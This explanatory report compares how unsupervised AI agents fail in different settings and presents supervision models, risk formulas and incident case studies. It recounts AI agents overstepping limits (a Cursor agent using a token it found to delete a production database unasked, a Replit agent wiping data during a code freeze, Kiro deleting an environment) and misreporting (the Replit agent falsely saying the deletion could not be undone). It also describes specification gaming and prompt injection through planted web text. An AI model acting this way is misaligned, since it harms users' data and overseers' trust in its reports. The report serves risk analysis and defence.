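# Where unsupervised AI agents are most exposed to failure: finance, advertising, cyber operations, procurement, social platforms and infrastructure compared

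## What is an unsupervised agent, and how does one fail?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions in pursuit of a goal. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On its own, such a model can only produce text in response to text, so an agent also has tools, which are functions that let it search the web, edit a file, send a message or make a payment. Each use of a tool is a tool call. Businesses and individuals now use agents to run software, buy goods, trade shares, manage advertising campaigns and post on social media. The agents' actions are often unsupervised, meaning that they take effect before anyone has reviewed them. The damage a bad action does varies greatly between kinds of work.

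IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, reports no consensus on what an agent is, only common features such as planning and acting over several steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide from the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance and the model fills in the parts. An agent's model chooses the sequence as it goes. Older trading programs also act without human approval, but a programmer wrote every rule they follow.

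### The loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to move Thursday's dentist appointment to next week. The agent has access to the user's calendar, email and web browser. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a request, and the same steps apply here.

1. The program around the model, which engineers call a harness, assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request.
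2. The model processes the prompt and outputs a request for a tool call: read the calendar for this week and next.
3. The harness makes the call and adds the result to the prompt. The appointment is on Thursday at ten, at a clinic on Hill Street.
4. The model processes the longer prompt and requests another call, to the clinic's booking page. The harness fetches the page and adds its text too.
5. The model picks Tuesday at nine, when the calendar is empty, and requests the call that changes the booking. The harness makes it, and at that moment the clinic's records change.
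6. The model now outputs a message to the user instead of a tool call, and the loop ends.

The model only produces text, and the harness and tools carry out the actions. Engineers can therefore set hard limits, which are restrictions that software outside the model enforces and the model's output cannot override. A model will probably follow a prompt that forbids appointments before eight, but a booking tool that rejects those times makes the rule a hard limit. Codex has both kinds of protection. Its prompt describes which files and network connections are open to the agent, and a sandbox (a sealed-off area of the computer) confines the commands it runs. But Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools, have to supply their own protection.

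The loop also carries errors forward, because each result is added to the text the model processes next. A date misread at step 3 therefore affects steps 4 and 5. The user may see only the final message, which can come after hundreds of tool calls and is a poor substitute for a record of them.

### Capability, permission and supervision

How much an agent can get done depends on the model's capability, the permissions its tools give it, and how closely a person supervises it. These are easy to confuse. If the user in the example switches to a more capable model, the agent gets better at choosing a suitable slot. If the user adds a payment tool, the agent gains permission to pay the clinic's bill. If the user has the agent ask before it rebooks anything, only the supervision changes.

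*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that supervision is a design decision and need not follow from capability. One of its examples is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without anyone looking, so it has narrow permissions and almost no supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has broad permissions and close supervision. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same distinction to regulated industries. "Autonomy" sometimes means only freedom from checking and sometimes also covers how detailed the agent's instructions are. IMDA uses it in the wider sense.

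Some permissions are riskier than others. An agent that can only read a database is less worrying than one that can write to it, and a tool that works inside a sandbox is less worrying than one that reaches another company's systems. General-purpose tools give the widest permission. An agent that controls a browser can do almost anything its user could do there, including things nobody had in mind when they switched it on. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, treats an agent's privileges as directly setting the level of risk. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a survey of publicly available agent tools, distinguishes the model, which determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, from the tools, which determine whether misbehaviour can turn into harmful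 action.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) observes that most attempts to evaluate autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. These can show that an agent is able to finish a task alone, but not whether its owner will leave it unsupervised or which tools it will have, because those depend on the deployment.

### Forms of supervision

Under the strictest supervision, the agent stops before every tool call and waits for a person to approve or refuse it. The dentist's patient would have to approve the calendar lookup, the visit to the clinic's page and the change of booking. The patient would see every step but save little effort, and someone who has approved forty harmless requests may well approve the next without reading it. IMDA recommends auditing the approvals because people tire of alerts and come to over-trust a system that has worked so far. A common compromise is for the agent to ask only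 before steps that matter, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set sum. This works if someone has picked the right steps beforehand.

Alternatively, a person watches the agent run, ready to interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that effective oversight does not require approving every action, only being in a position to step in when it matters. Someone watching can stop a long search that is heading the wrong way, but can't react in time to stop a booking change that completes in under a second. Many individual actions under this arrangement are therefore unsupervised, even though someone is watching.

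Review can also come afterwards, when someone reads the log of what the agent did. This prevents harm only if the action can still be reversed, though it may stop the next one. There may also be no review at all, which can look identical from the outside because the agent still leaves a log, even if nobody reads it. The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't clearly distinguish these arrangements, since it can mean a person who must approve an action or one who is only in a position to stop it.

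Engineers ranked levels of automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. The essay already places some research systems at this level, while *Defining AI Agents* repeats a claim that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. These positions can be reconciled, because an agent may finish a whole task without anyone reviewing it even though a person chose the goal and provided the tools. It is therefore more useful to ask which actions go unsupervised than whether an agent is autonomous.

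Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that replaces a person's approval of each action on most plans for the company's coding agent. In Anthropic's tests, the check stopped more dangerous commands than people did, but the company still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. An action that passes such a check is unsupervised because no person saw it, even though software checked it.

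### Four kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a plain mistake, such as booking the Tuesday after the one the user wanted. The model may have misread a record, invented a fact (hallucination) or misunderstood a loose instruction. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes files still in use because they match the word "old". A chatbot makes the same sorts of errors, but a reader has the chance to notice them before acting on its answer.

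An agent can also reach the goal by means the user did not want, which is usually called specification gaming. For example, an agent that finds no free slot might cancel another patient's appointment to make one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that is told to keep a system running and switches off security updates because they require a restart. In a public note, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applies the term to an assistant that gets its user into a gym class partly by taking someone else off the waiting list. Such failures are hard to catch because the task succeeds, so a check that only tests whether the user got the appointment will pass. Better models should make fewer plain mistakes, but there is less reason to expect them to find fewer loopholes, since finding one takes skill. Narrow permissions are the surer protection, because an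 agent that can only request a free slot cannot cancel anyone's appointment.

The third kind is manipulation by an outsider. For example, a line hidden in the clinic's web page instructs any visiting AI assistant to email its user's calendar to a stranger, and the agent does. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because, in step 4 of the loop, the model receives the user's request and the contents of the web page as parts of one long text. Current models, as Syed and colleagues explain, do not reliably separate the instructions they should trust from the other text. Developers label the parts of a prompt by source and train models to give some labels more weight than others. This makes an attack harder, but the separation is still a learned tendency and can fail.

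The attacker only has to place text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, a product listing or a tool description, and needs no access to the user's computer or accounts. Stein identifies two things that make an attack more likely to succeed. An agent that browses the open web is more likely to encounter planted text, and only an agent with tools can act on it. An agent that reads only its owner's files is much harder to reach. When an attack succeeds, the agent acts with its user's authority, so the resulting records can look entirely legitimate.

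The fourth kind is correlated failure, in which many agents go wrong in the same way at once. For example, an update to a popular model might make booking agents across Europe read 7/4 as 4 July instead of 7 April. Each error would be small, but because the agents share a model, there would be too many errors at once for clinics to sort out by telephone. A shared data source or a single planted instruction could have the same effect. Testing one agent at a time may not reveal the scale of the problem, which appears only when many agents fail together. In a cascade, by contrast, one agent's error passes down a chain. IMDA gives the hypothetical example of a made-up inventory figure that leads other agents to order too much or too little. Stein warns that one bad update to a widely used model could set off correlated failures in finance or critical infrastructure, but describes the broader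 structural harms of large-scale agent use as mostly theoretical so far.

Deliberate misuse is different from failure. An agent that runs a fraud for its owner does what its owner wanted and harms other people.

### Why the setting matters

Take a single error and hold it fixed: an agent looks up a name, gets two matches and acts on the wrong record.

An agent drafting a letter to a bank customer might quote somebody else's balance, but an employee who reads the draft before sending it can correct the figure in a few minutes. An agent working in the bank's live database might close the wrong customer's account. Other programs begin to act on the change straight away, and payments start to bounce. Staff can restore the account once they notice, but they cannot undo a missed rent payment. An agent placing a share order might buy into the wrong company. The trade may go through within moments,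 and the seller will ordinarily keep the money. The bank can resell the shares, but only at the market price at the time.

The model makes the same error in all three cases, and a test of the model alone would count it three times. The setting determines how much harm the error does. It also affects how often things go wrong, since some kinds of work expose an agent to hostile text all day and others hardly ever do. Syed and colleagues sort deployments into risk tiers by their likely consequences, with scheduling in a moderate tier, financial accounts and code deployment in a high one, and healthcare and critical infrastructure at the top. That is a sensible start, but one tier for a whole line of business is too coarse when all three versions of the error could happen in the same bank. A finer comparison has to consider how fast harm arrives, whether anyone can undo it, who wants the agent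 to fail, how much is at stake and who can see what happened.

Seven settings differ enough on these points to be worth comparing:

- In production software and cloud computing, agents write code, change configurations and run commands on the live systems that customers depend on.
- In power, water and other physical systems, agents interpret readings from equipment and, where operators allow it, adjust the equipment.
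- In cyber attack and defence, attackers use AI to scout networks, build attack tools and analyse stolen data, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports, while defenders use it to find weaknesses and sort through alerts.
- In financial markets, agents research investments and place orders for shares, currencies and cryptocurrencies.
- In payments and procurement, agents compare offers, negotiate with suppliers, approve invoices and spend money on behalf of a person or a firm.
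- In advertising and persuasion, agents write advertisements, choose who sees them, set bids and budgets, and talk to potential customers or voters.
- On social platforms, agents run accounts that post, reply and send messages to people and to other agents.

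## What makes a failure in one setting worse than in another?

The seven settings can be compared on five measurable criteria: speed, reversibility, adversarial counterparties, stakes and monitoring. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses almost the same criteria to work out how much autonomy to give AI models that write, defend and attack software. Its terms are time-criticality, reversibility, adversarial exposure, consequence and verifiability.

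### Speed

Speed matters because it determines whether a person could have stepped in. The review window is the time between an agent's action and the point at which nobody can prevent its harm. A simple measure of speed is this window divided by the time a competent person needs to review the action. If a bank has thirty minutes to stop a mistaken transfer and a clerk needs ten minutes to check it, the ratio is 3. If a deletion takes effect in a second and checking it takes a minute, the ratio is 1/60, so a person can review it only beforehand.

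Review time has to include the time an action waits to be reviewed. If the agent makes a hundred transfers at once, the clerk can check only three of them before the review window closes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that failures among connected agents can spread faster than people can intervene, and that review procedures built around human working speed become overloaded. Some agents do ask for approval, but too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a request that follows an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

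### Reversibility

An undo button is weak evidence that an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the agent must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the changed state. A company can delete a public message its agent posted by mistake, but if customers have read it, the third requirement is not met. A usable measure of reversibility would therefore give how much of the harm can be undone, how long this takes and what it costs.

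Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable (a further action, such as a refund, brings things to an acceptable state at a known cost), hard to recover, and irreversible. In their draft ratings of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, 333 tools have no effect and 115 of the other 203 are irreversible. These figures count the tools available, not how often agents use them. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, 75 matched the draft and 67 came out as less reversible, partly because of different assumptions about who might have seen a change.

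Their experiments also show that undoing an action can cause new damage. After an agent edited a file and a second writer changed a different paragraph, the researchers restored the saved copy. In all four versions of the test, this erased the second writer's work along with the agent's edit. Merging the saved copy with the later changes preserved the second writer's work, but when both edits fell on the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict.

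An action can become harder to reverse as other people build on it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) assigns each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which depends on the task's tools and is known before work begins. This ratio is a useful first estimate, but a database change that is easy to reverse at noon may be hard to reverse by evening.

How reversible a failure is depends on backups and contracts as well as the action itself. Deleting a table does far less harm if there is an hourly backup. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises keeping backups where the same failure can't reach them, since an agent whose credentials also open the backup store can destroy both the data and its backup. A mistaken order may cost only the postage, rather than the full price, if the seller accepts returns. The same action could therefore have a very different reversibility figure in another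 organisation.

### Adversarial counterparties

In some settings, people who gain from an agent's errors can influence what it reads. Two quantities would measure this: the share of the agent's reading material that outsiders can write, and the profit an outsider could make from an error after paying for the attack. Reid and colleagues offer a coarser scale based on who governs the agents that interact. At one end, a single organisation controls all of them. In the middle, several organisations accept common rules. At the other end, agents meet on the open internet with nobody to vouch for either side.

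Adversaries also make past failure rates a poor guide to future ones. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by two US Federal Reserve staff in a personal capacity, contrasts this with bank lending. Past defaults help a bank predict future ones because economic conditions aren't chosen to make borrowers default. Attackers look for the method that does the most harm for the least effort, and switch when a defence starts to work. If an agent runs for a year without failures before attackers take an interest in it, that record is little help in predicting how it will do the year after.

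### Stakes

The stakes in a setting are the size of the loss from a failure and how far that loss spreads. Losses are easiest to compare in money, but Nagaraj and Lee point out that there is no defensible way to convert a leaked customer record or a broken rule into dollars. Listing different kinds of harm separately is therefore safer.

A failure can spread as far as the agent's blast radius, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* defines as everything one mistake can reach before the agent needs a new authorisation. Credentials, file permissions and network connections determine the blast radius, and a warning in the prompt does not reduce it. An organisation can therefore estimate it before any accident by listing what the agent's credentials give it access to. The list should include permissions the agent never normally uses, since Nagaraj and Lee expect attackers to activate them.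 It should also include whatever depends on what the agent can change. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) treats this dependence as a separate source of risk. For example, an edit to a company-wide email template changes one file but affects everyone who uses it.

### Monitoring

Monitoring is feasible to the extent that someone will notice a failure in time to act. An organisation can test this by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers catch within the review window. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, time, workload and recovery, since having an approval button proves little. Reading the finished output is not enough, because AI systems make errors in patterns that reading does not reliably catch, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues.

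Safeguards also affect how often an agent's actions are unsafe. Shang and colleagues gave 20 models partly completed tasks, asked each for its next action, and varied one feature of the situation at a time. When they removed the check that could have intercepted the action, 52.3% of the cases that had been safe became unsafe. Part of this may follow from how safety was defined, since the same proposed action can be safe with a confirmation step and unsafe without one. But a careful agent would have compensated for the missing check, and the models often did not. A failure rate measured in a well-guarded setting may therefore underestimate the rate in an unguarded one.

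### How the criteria interact

No single criterion is a reliable guide to how serious a failure is. Suppose an agent locks a thousand employees out of their accounts in one second, but complaints arrive immediately and an administrator reverses the change within ten minutes. Another agent sets a research archive to delete its files after thirty days. Anyone could cancel the instruction before then, but nobody checks, and the only copies are lost. The first failure is much faster but does far less damage. The long review window in the second case didn't help because nobody was monitoring the archive.

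Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, combine several of the criteria in a single score, which they designed for insurers. Their method works from the trace, the log of every tool call an agent made during a task. Each action gets an irreversibility weight from 0 to 1. The weights include:

| Action | Irreversibility weight |
|---|---|
| Read, search or dry run | 0.00 |
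| Write to a version-controlled file | 0.10 |
| Database insert with rollback | 0.20 |
| Delete with a way to restore | 0.70 |
| Email or other external message | 0.80 |
| Committed financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Permanent deletion | 1.00 |

The method then scores the action's blast radius, the uncertainty about whether it is right, its timing within the task, and how clearly the log ties any loss to the agent (attribution). It combines them as follows:

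action score = irreversibility × (w₁ × blast radius + w₂ × uncertainty + w₃ × timing + w₄ × attribution)

Irreversibility multiplies everything else, so an action that changes nothing scores zero, however uncertain it was. The weights w₁ to w₄ add up to 1 and vary by domain. In coding, blast radius has the largest weight, 0.35, because one edit can spread through many systems. In finance, attribution has a weight of 0.50, because establishing who was responsible matters so much.

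In the researchers' worked example, an agent repairs some date-handling code and then runs a migration, a bulk change to the records in a live database. Eight of its ten actions only read data or run tests, and score zero. The code edit scores 0.08. The migration has an irreversibility weight of 0.90, so it scores 0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90), or about 0.62. The task's score is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average among the worst actions, so that many harmless actions cannot offset one dangerous action. The result is 0.29, which the method converts to a 22% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

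Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real runs by coding agents. In the simulation, charging every customer of a product the same premium missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, and pricing from traces cut the error to $569. On the real runs, the method sent a task for review or into a sandbox only when the expected saving exceeded the cost. It intervened in 18.8% of tasks and reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. Experts audited 300 labelled runs and left 295 of the labels unchanged.

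These results support the method's logic more than its numbers. The dollar losses come from scenarios based on public incidents, because insurers don't yet have a body of claims for agent failures. Leaving out irreversibility damaged the ranking of risks more than leaving out any other factor, lowering its correlation with the true ranking from 0.95 to 0.75, but this was in a simulation that generated the factors from the failure probability. On 5,000 real coding runs, the score ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

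The order of the irreversibility weights is sensible, but no data support the exact values, such as 0.90 for a payment and 0.80 for an email. Xu and colleagues tell users to change the weights where backups, transaction logs or approval steps make an action easier to reverse. The domain weights are a worse guide to harm. A clear log raises the attribution score and therefore the risk score, which suits an insurer estimating claims, even though the log also makes a failure easier to catch.

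### Expected loss

Nagaraj and Lee propose the simpler rule that severity is roughly reversibility times blast radius. "Reversibility" here has to mean difficulty of reversal, because otherwise the most easily reversed actions would count as the most severe. Their fuller version avoids this ambiguity by multiplying the size of the harm by the share that nobody recovers. The recovered share is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If those chances are 80% and 90%, the organisation recovers 72% of the harm and bears the other 28%.

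The rule is part of a formula modelled on bank lending, where the expected loss on a loan is the probability of default times the share of the debt lost times the amount owed. For an agent, Nagaraj and Lee multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius. The probability grows with the length of the task, so a 0.1% chance of a harmful action at each step becomes a 9.5% chance of at least one over a hundred steps.

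To compare whole settings, the formula also needs the number of actions and the chance that review fails:

expected loss = unsupervised actions × failure rate × chance of missing the failure in the review window × share of the harm that cannot be undone × loss per failure

Speed and monitoring together determine the chance that nobody catches a failure in time. Adversaries mainly make failures more frequent. The loss from each failure depends partly on how far the damage spreads. If someone catches a failure while its harm can still be prevented, the loss counts as zero.

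The following illustration uses invented numbers for one month in two settings.

| | Answering customers' delivery questions | Changing live databases |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised actions | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of missing the failure | 50% | 25% |
| Share that cannot be undone | 40% | 40% |
| Loss per failure | $5 | $500,000 |
| **Expected loss** | **$10,000** | **$10,000** |

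The totals are equal, but the sensible response differs. If a person needs ten minutes to check a database change, checking all 200 takes 33 hours and could save up to $10,000. Checking a million replies at thirty seconds each could save no more than that but takes more than 8,000 hours, so better automatic checks are the only realistic option for the replies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends calibrating human approval to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action.

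Multiplying averages like this assumes the factors are independent, and often they are not. Suppose one delivery question in ten comes from a fraudster. The agent fails on 5.5% of those, and reviewers miss 95% of the failures because the fraudster has disguised them. On the honest questions, the agent fails 0.5% of the time and reviewers miss 45% of the failures. The average failure rate is still 1% and the average miss rate is still 50%, but reviewers now miss 7,250 failures a month instead of 5,000, and the expected loss is $14,500.

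Ghanem's general result is that the true rate of missed failures equals the product of the two averages plus their covariance. The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for the agent are also hard for the reviewer. Planted errors can therefore make reviewers look better than they are, so the formula should use the share of the agent's own failures that reviewers miss. Ghanem expects a larger gap when the reviewer is an AI model that shares training data or ancestry with the agent, but nobody has measured this across building, defending and testing together.

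Nagaraj and Lee simulate a stronger version, in which an attack simultaneously makes harmful actions more likely, recovery less likely and the blast radius wider. Multiplying the averages of these factors gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the actual figure in the simulation is $1,775, or 2.1 times as much. Attacks occur in 3% of sessions but account for 98% of the worst 1%. The researchers chose the inputs and built the link between the factors into the model, so the simulation shows how large the error from multiplying averages can be, not how large it is in practice.

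Averages also hide rare, extreme losses. In the illustration, the delivery agent loses about $10,000 every month. The database agent loses about the same on average, but through a missed failure roughly once in twenty months that costs $200,000 after recovery. It would have no missed failures in 55% of years, so its owner could easily conclude that it was safe. Losses in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation are even more skewed, with one session in a thousand losing at least $373,000, or 210 times the average.

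Running many agents evens out such losses only if the agents fail independently. In the same simulation, the reserve needed to cover losses in 99% of cases was $153 per agent for a fleet of 256 independent agents and $782 per agent when all 256 shared a model. The average loss per agent can be the same in both fleets, so the expected-loss formula alone does not reflect the effect of correlated failure. A comparison of settings should therefore report a plausible worst-case loss alongside the average.

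Even a large reserve of money cannot repair some harms, such as the leak of secret data. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the only protection against irreversible harm is never to give the agent the power to take the action that causes it. Their proof assumes that review cannot intercept the action, which is too pessimistic where a person must approve it first. But in their simulation, reviewers could not examine every action and blocked 90% of the harmful ones they did examine, so about 660 irreversible losses per million sessions still occurred.

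## What happens when agents run production software and cloud systems?

Engineers call the live version of their software "production". Most also keep a second copy, called "staging", where they can try a change before it reaches customers. Agents now work in both. A coding agent writes a change, runs the tests and, if it has permission, deploys the result to customers. Agents also change configurations, such as how much memory a service gets or who may connect to it. They respond to outages and delete servers, disks and databases that look unused but still cost money every month. This kind of work makes up a large share of what agents do.

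Running cloud systems suits language models because engineers already do it by typing text commands. But the command that deletes a database is about as short as the one that lists its contents, and a cloud service will carry out either in seconds.

### How a small error becomes a large one

A program sends a cloud service a token, a string of characters that works like a password, to prove that it is allowed to act. The token's scope is the set of actions it permits. A script that adds web addresses to a company's site needs only a token that permits that action. A token that opens the whole account works equally well, and the company has no reason to notice the difference while only the script uses it. But an agent can read any file its sandbox allows, and if one contains the token, the agent can take any action in the token's scope.

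People who delete something on a website usually have to click through a warning or type the item's name. Programs use the service's API (application programming interface), which often has no such step because an automatic script could not respond to it. Without that step, a mistaken deletion takes effect at once.

Backups are the remaining protection, but they have to survive the accident. A copy on the same disk as the live data helps after a bad edit, but deleting the disk deletes the copy too.

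A company can survive any one of these weaknesses. The mistaken command fails if the token is narrow, and the company can restore its data if the backups are stored elsewhere. PocketOS, a small American software company, had a broad token, an API that required no confirmation, and backups on the same disk as its database.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes the software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent from the company Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Its database was on Railway, a cloud host. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

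1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details it had were not the ones the system expected.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses, but it also permitted deletions.
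4. The agent sent Railway's API a single request to delete the volume. The API did not ask for confirmation, and the volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds.
5. The backups on the same volume went too. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive publicly within ten minutes. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer customers who no longer had accounts in the restored database.

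More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By then the rental firms were working again from the old backup, with large gaps. Euronews (2026) reports that Crane confirmed on the Monday that the lost data had been recovered. Abdelwahab, Railway's developer relations engineer, also writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data back.

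PocketOS therefore permanently lost almost no data. The harm was a weekend of disruption for the company and its customers, and Crane expected the billing records to take weeks of work. But PocketOS could not have restored the recent data itself. Railway keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails, and these presumably made the recovery possible. The action was not reversible by Waghmare and Sufi's standard, which rules out relying on outside help.

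When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote what Crane calls a confession, saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This account fits the events but is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain an error will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct. The record of tool calls is better evidence. The agent also listed the safety rules in its prompt, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. These rules did not stop the deletion because no hard limit enforced them.

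### Who was to blame?

Crane blames Cursor first. Cursor's maker advertised guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems, and a "Plan Mode" that limits the agent to reading until a person approves its plan. Crane also lists earlier failures, including a critical Plan Mode bug that a Cursor team member acknowledged in December 2025 after an agent kept running commands against a user's explicit order. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had Plan Mode switched on, which strongly affects how much Cursor is to blame, and defers the question of whether Anthropic's model was at fault.

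The criticism of Railway is better documented, because Railway concedes most of it. Abdelwahab confirms that the API deleted volumes immediately, while customers who deleted one through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The API now has the same delay, which a Railway employee also confirmed in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* (sungkhum). Railway also delays the deletion of the backups. Its documentation had listed the fact that wiping a volume deletes all its backups as a known limit, which Crane calls "buried". Railway puts the limit more plainly in its Postgres guide, where it tells customers that these backups do not protect against deleting the volume and that they need a separate export for that.

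Crane writes that every Railway token has full control of the account. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one workspace or one project existed, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab does not describe one that permits changes to web addresses but forbids deletions. A token for the production project alone might therefore still have been able to delete the production volume.

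Information Age reports that social media users also criticised PocketOS, accusing Crane of giving the agent too much access, and that Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it." This is true but a poor defence, because an agent's real permissions include every credential it can find. A company that leaves a powerful token in a readable file has unintentionally given the agent that power. PocketOS also had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Still, Crane did not know what the token could do, and a small company can reasonably expect a button labelled "backup" to protect against the loss of a disk.

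### Replit, Amazon and a Swedish television series

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which barred any changes, and had repeated the warning eleven times in capital letters. After its database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that wiped records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. SaaStr had not realised that the development and live versions of the app shared a database.

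The agent then falsely told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data by hand, while SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed the database was restored from a backup. SaaStr writes that the false statement nearly prevented the recovery. An agent that has just caused an accident is an unreliable source of advice on how to repair it, and Lemkin told Fortune that the right response would have been to challenge what it said.

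The best-known case at a large company is disputed, though more over blame than over facts. In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending stopped working in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that cited four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, that it chose to delete and recreate the environment, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires.

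In a public reply, Amazon blames user error, saying that someone misconfigured a role that any tool or person could then have misused. It adds that no customer asked about the interruption. Amazon also told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, which concedes that they were involved. Both sides therefore describe an agent with more permission than anyone intended. They disagree about whether an engineer with the same permissions would have done the same thing, and no published evidence settles this. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to production, would help in either case.

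The Financial Times also reported a second AI-related outage. Amazon denies that the outage affected its cloud business, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in the company.

A later episode at Amazon's retail site shows that having a person act on an AI tool's advice does not always prevent failures. After several outages in March 2026, Amazon said that one involved an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document prepared for a meeting had named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer run of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

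The case with the largest lasting loss also has the weakest evidence that an agent was responsible. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality series *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes the newspaper's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost. TV4 investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor" and not to AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The raw footage survived, but the backup system had failed, so the loss would have been just as severe whoever deleted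 the files. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* concludes that outsiders cannot yet tell whether AI was to blame, so the case should not be counted as an established agent failure.

| Case | What both sides accept | What rests on one side's account |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The agent used a token it found to delete the live volume; Railway recovered the data | The agent's task and its search for the token; the effect on rental firms (Crane) |
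| Replit | The agent deleted live data; the data came back | The eleven warnings (Lemkin) |
| Amazon | A service failed in one region; permissions were too broad | The 13 hours and the choice to "delete and recreate" (anonymous employees) |
| Television edit | The edit is gone and the premiere has moved | An agent did it (anonymous sources); a person did it (TV4) |

In the first three cases, no attacker was involved. The agent had permission to destroy something live, and nobody approved the particular action. The PocketOS and Replit agents could also reach live data from environments their users thought were safe for experiments. In July 2026, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, made a similar error when it mistook a developer's production database for a test one. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that backups saved only part of the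 data.

These cases look typical of how agents fail, but they cannot show how often, because dramatic accidents attract attention. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases without an attacker. According to РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, Cyera found that the agent nearly always had access to a command line or code repository and did not ask before running dangerous commands.

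### When an agent keeps repairing

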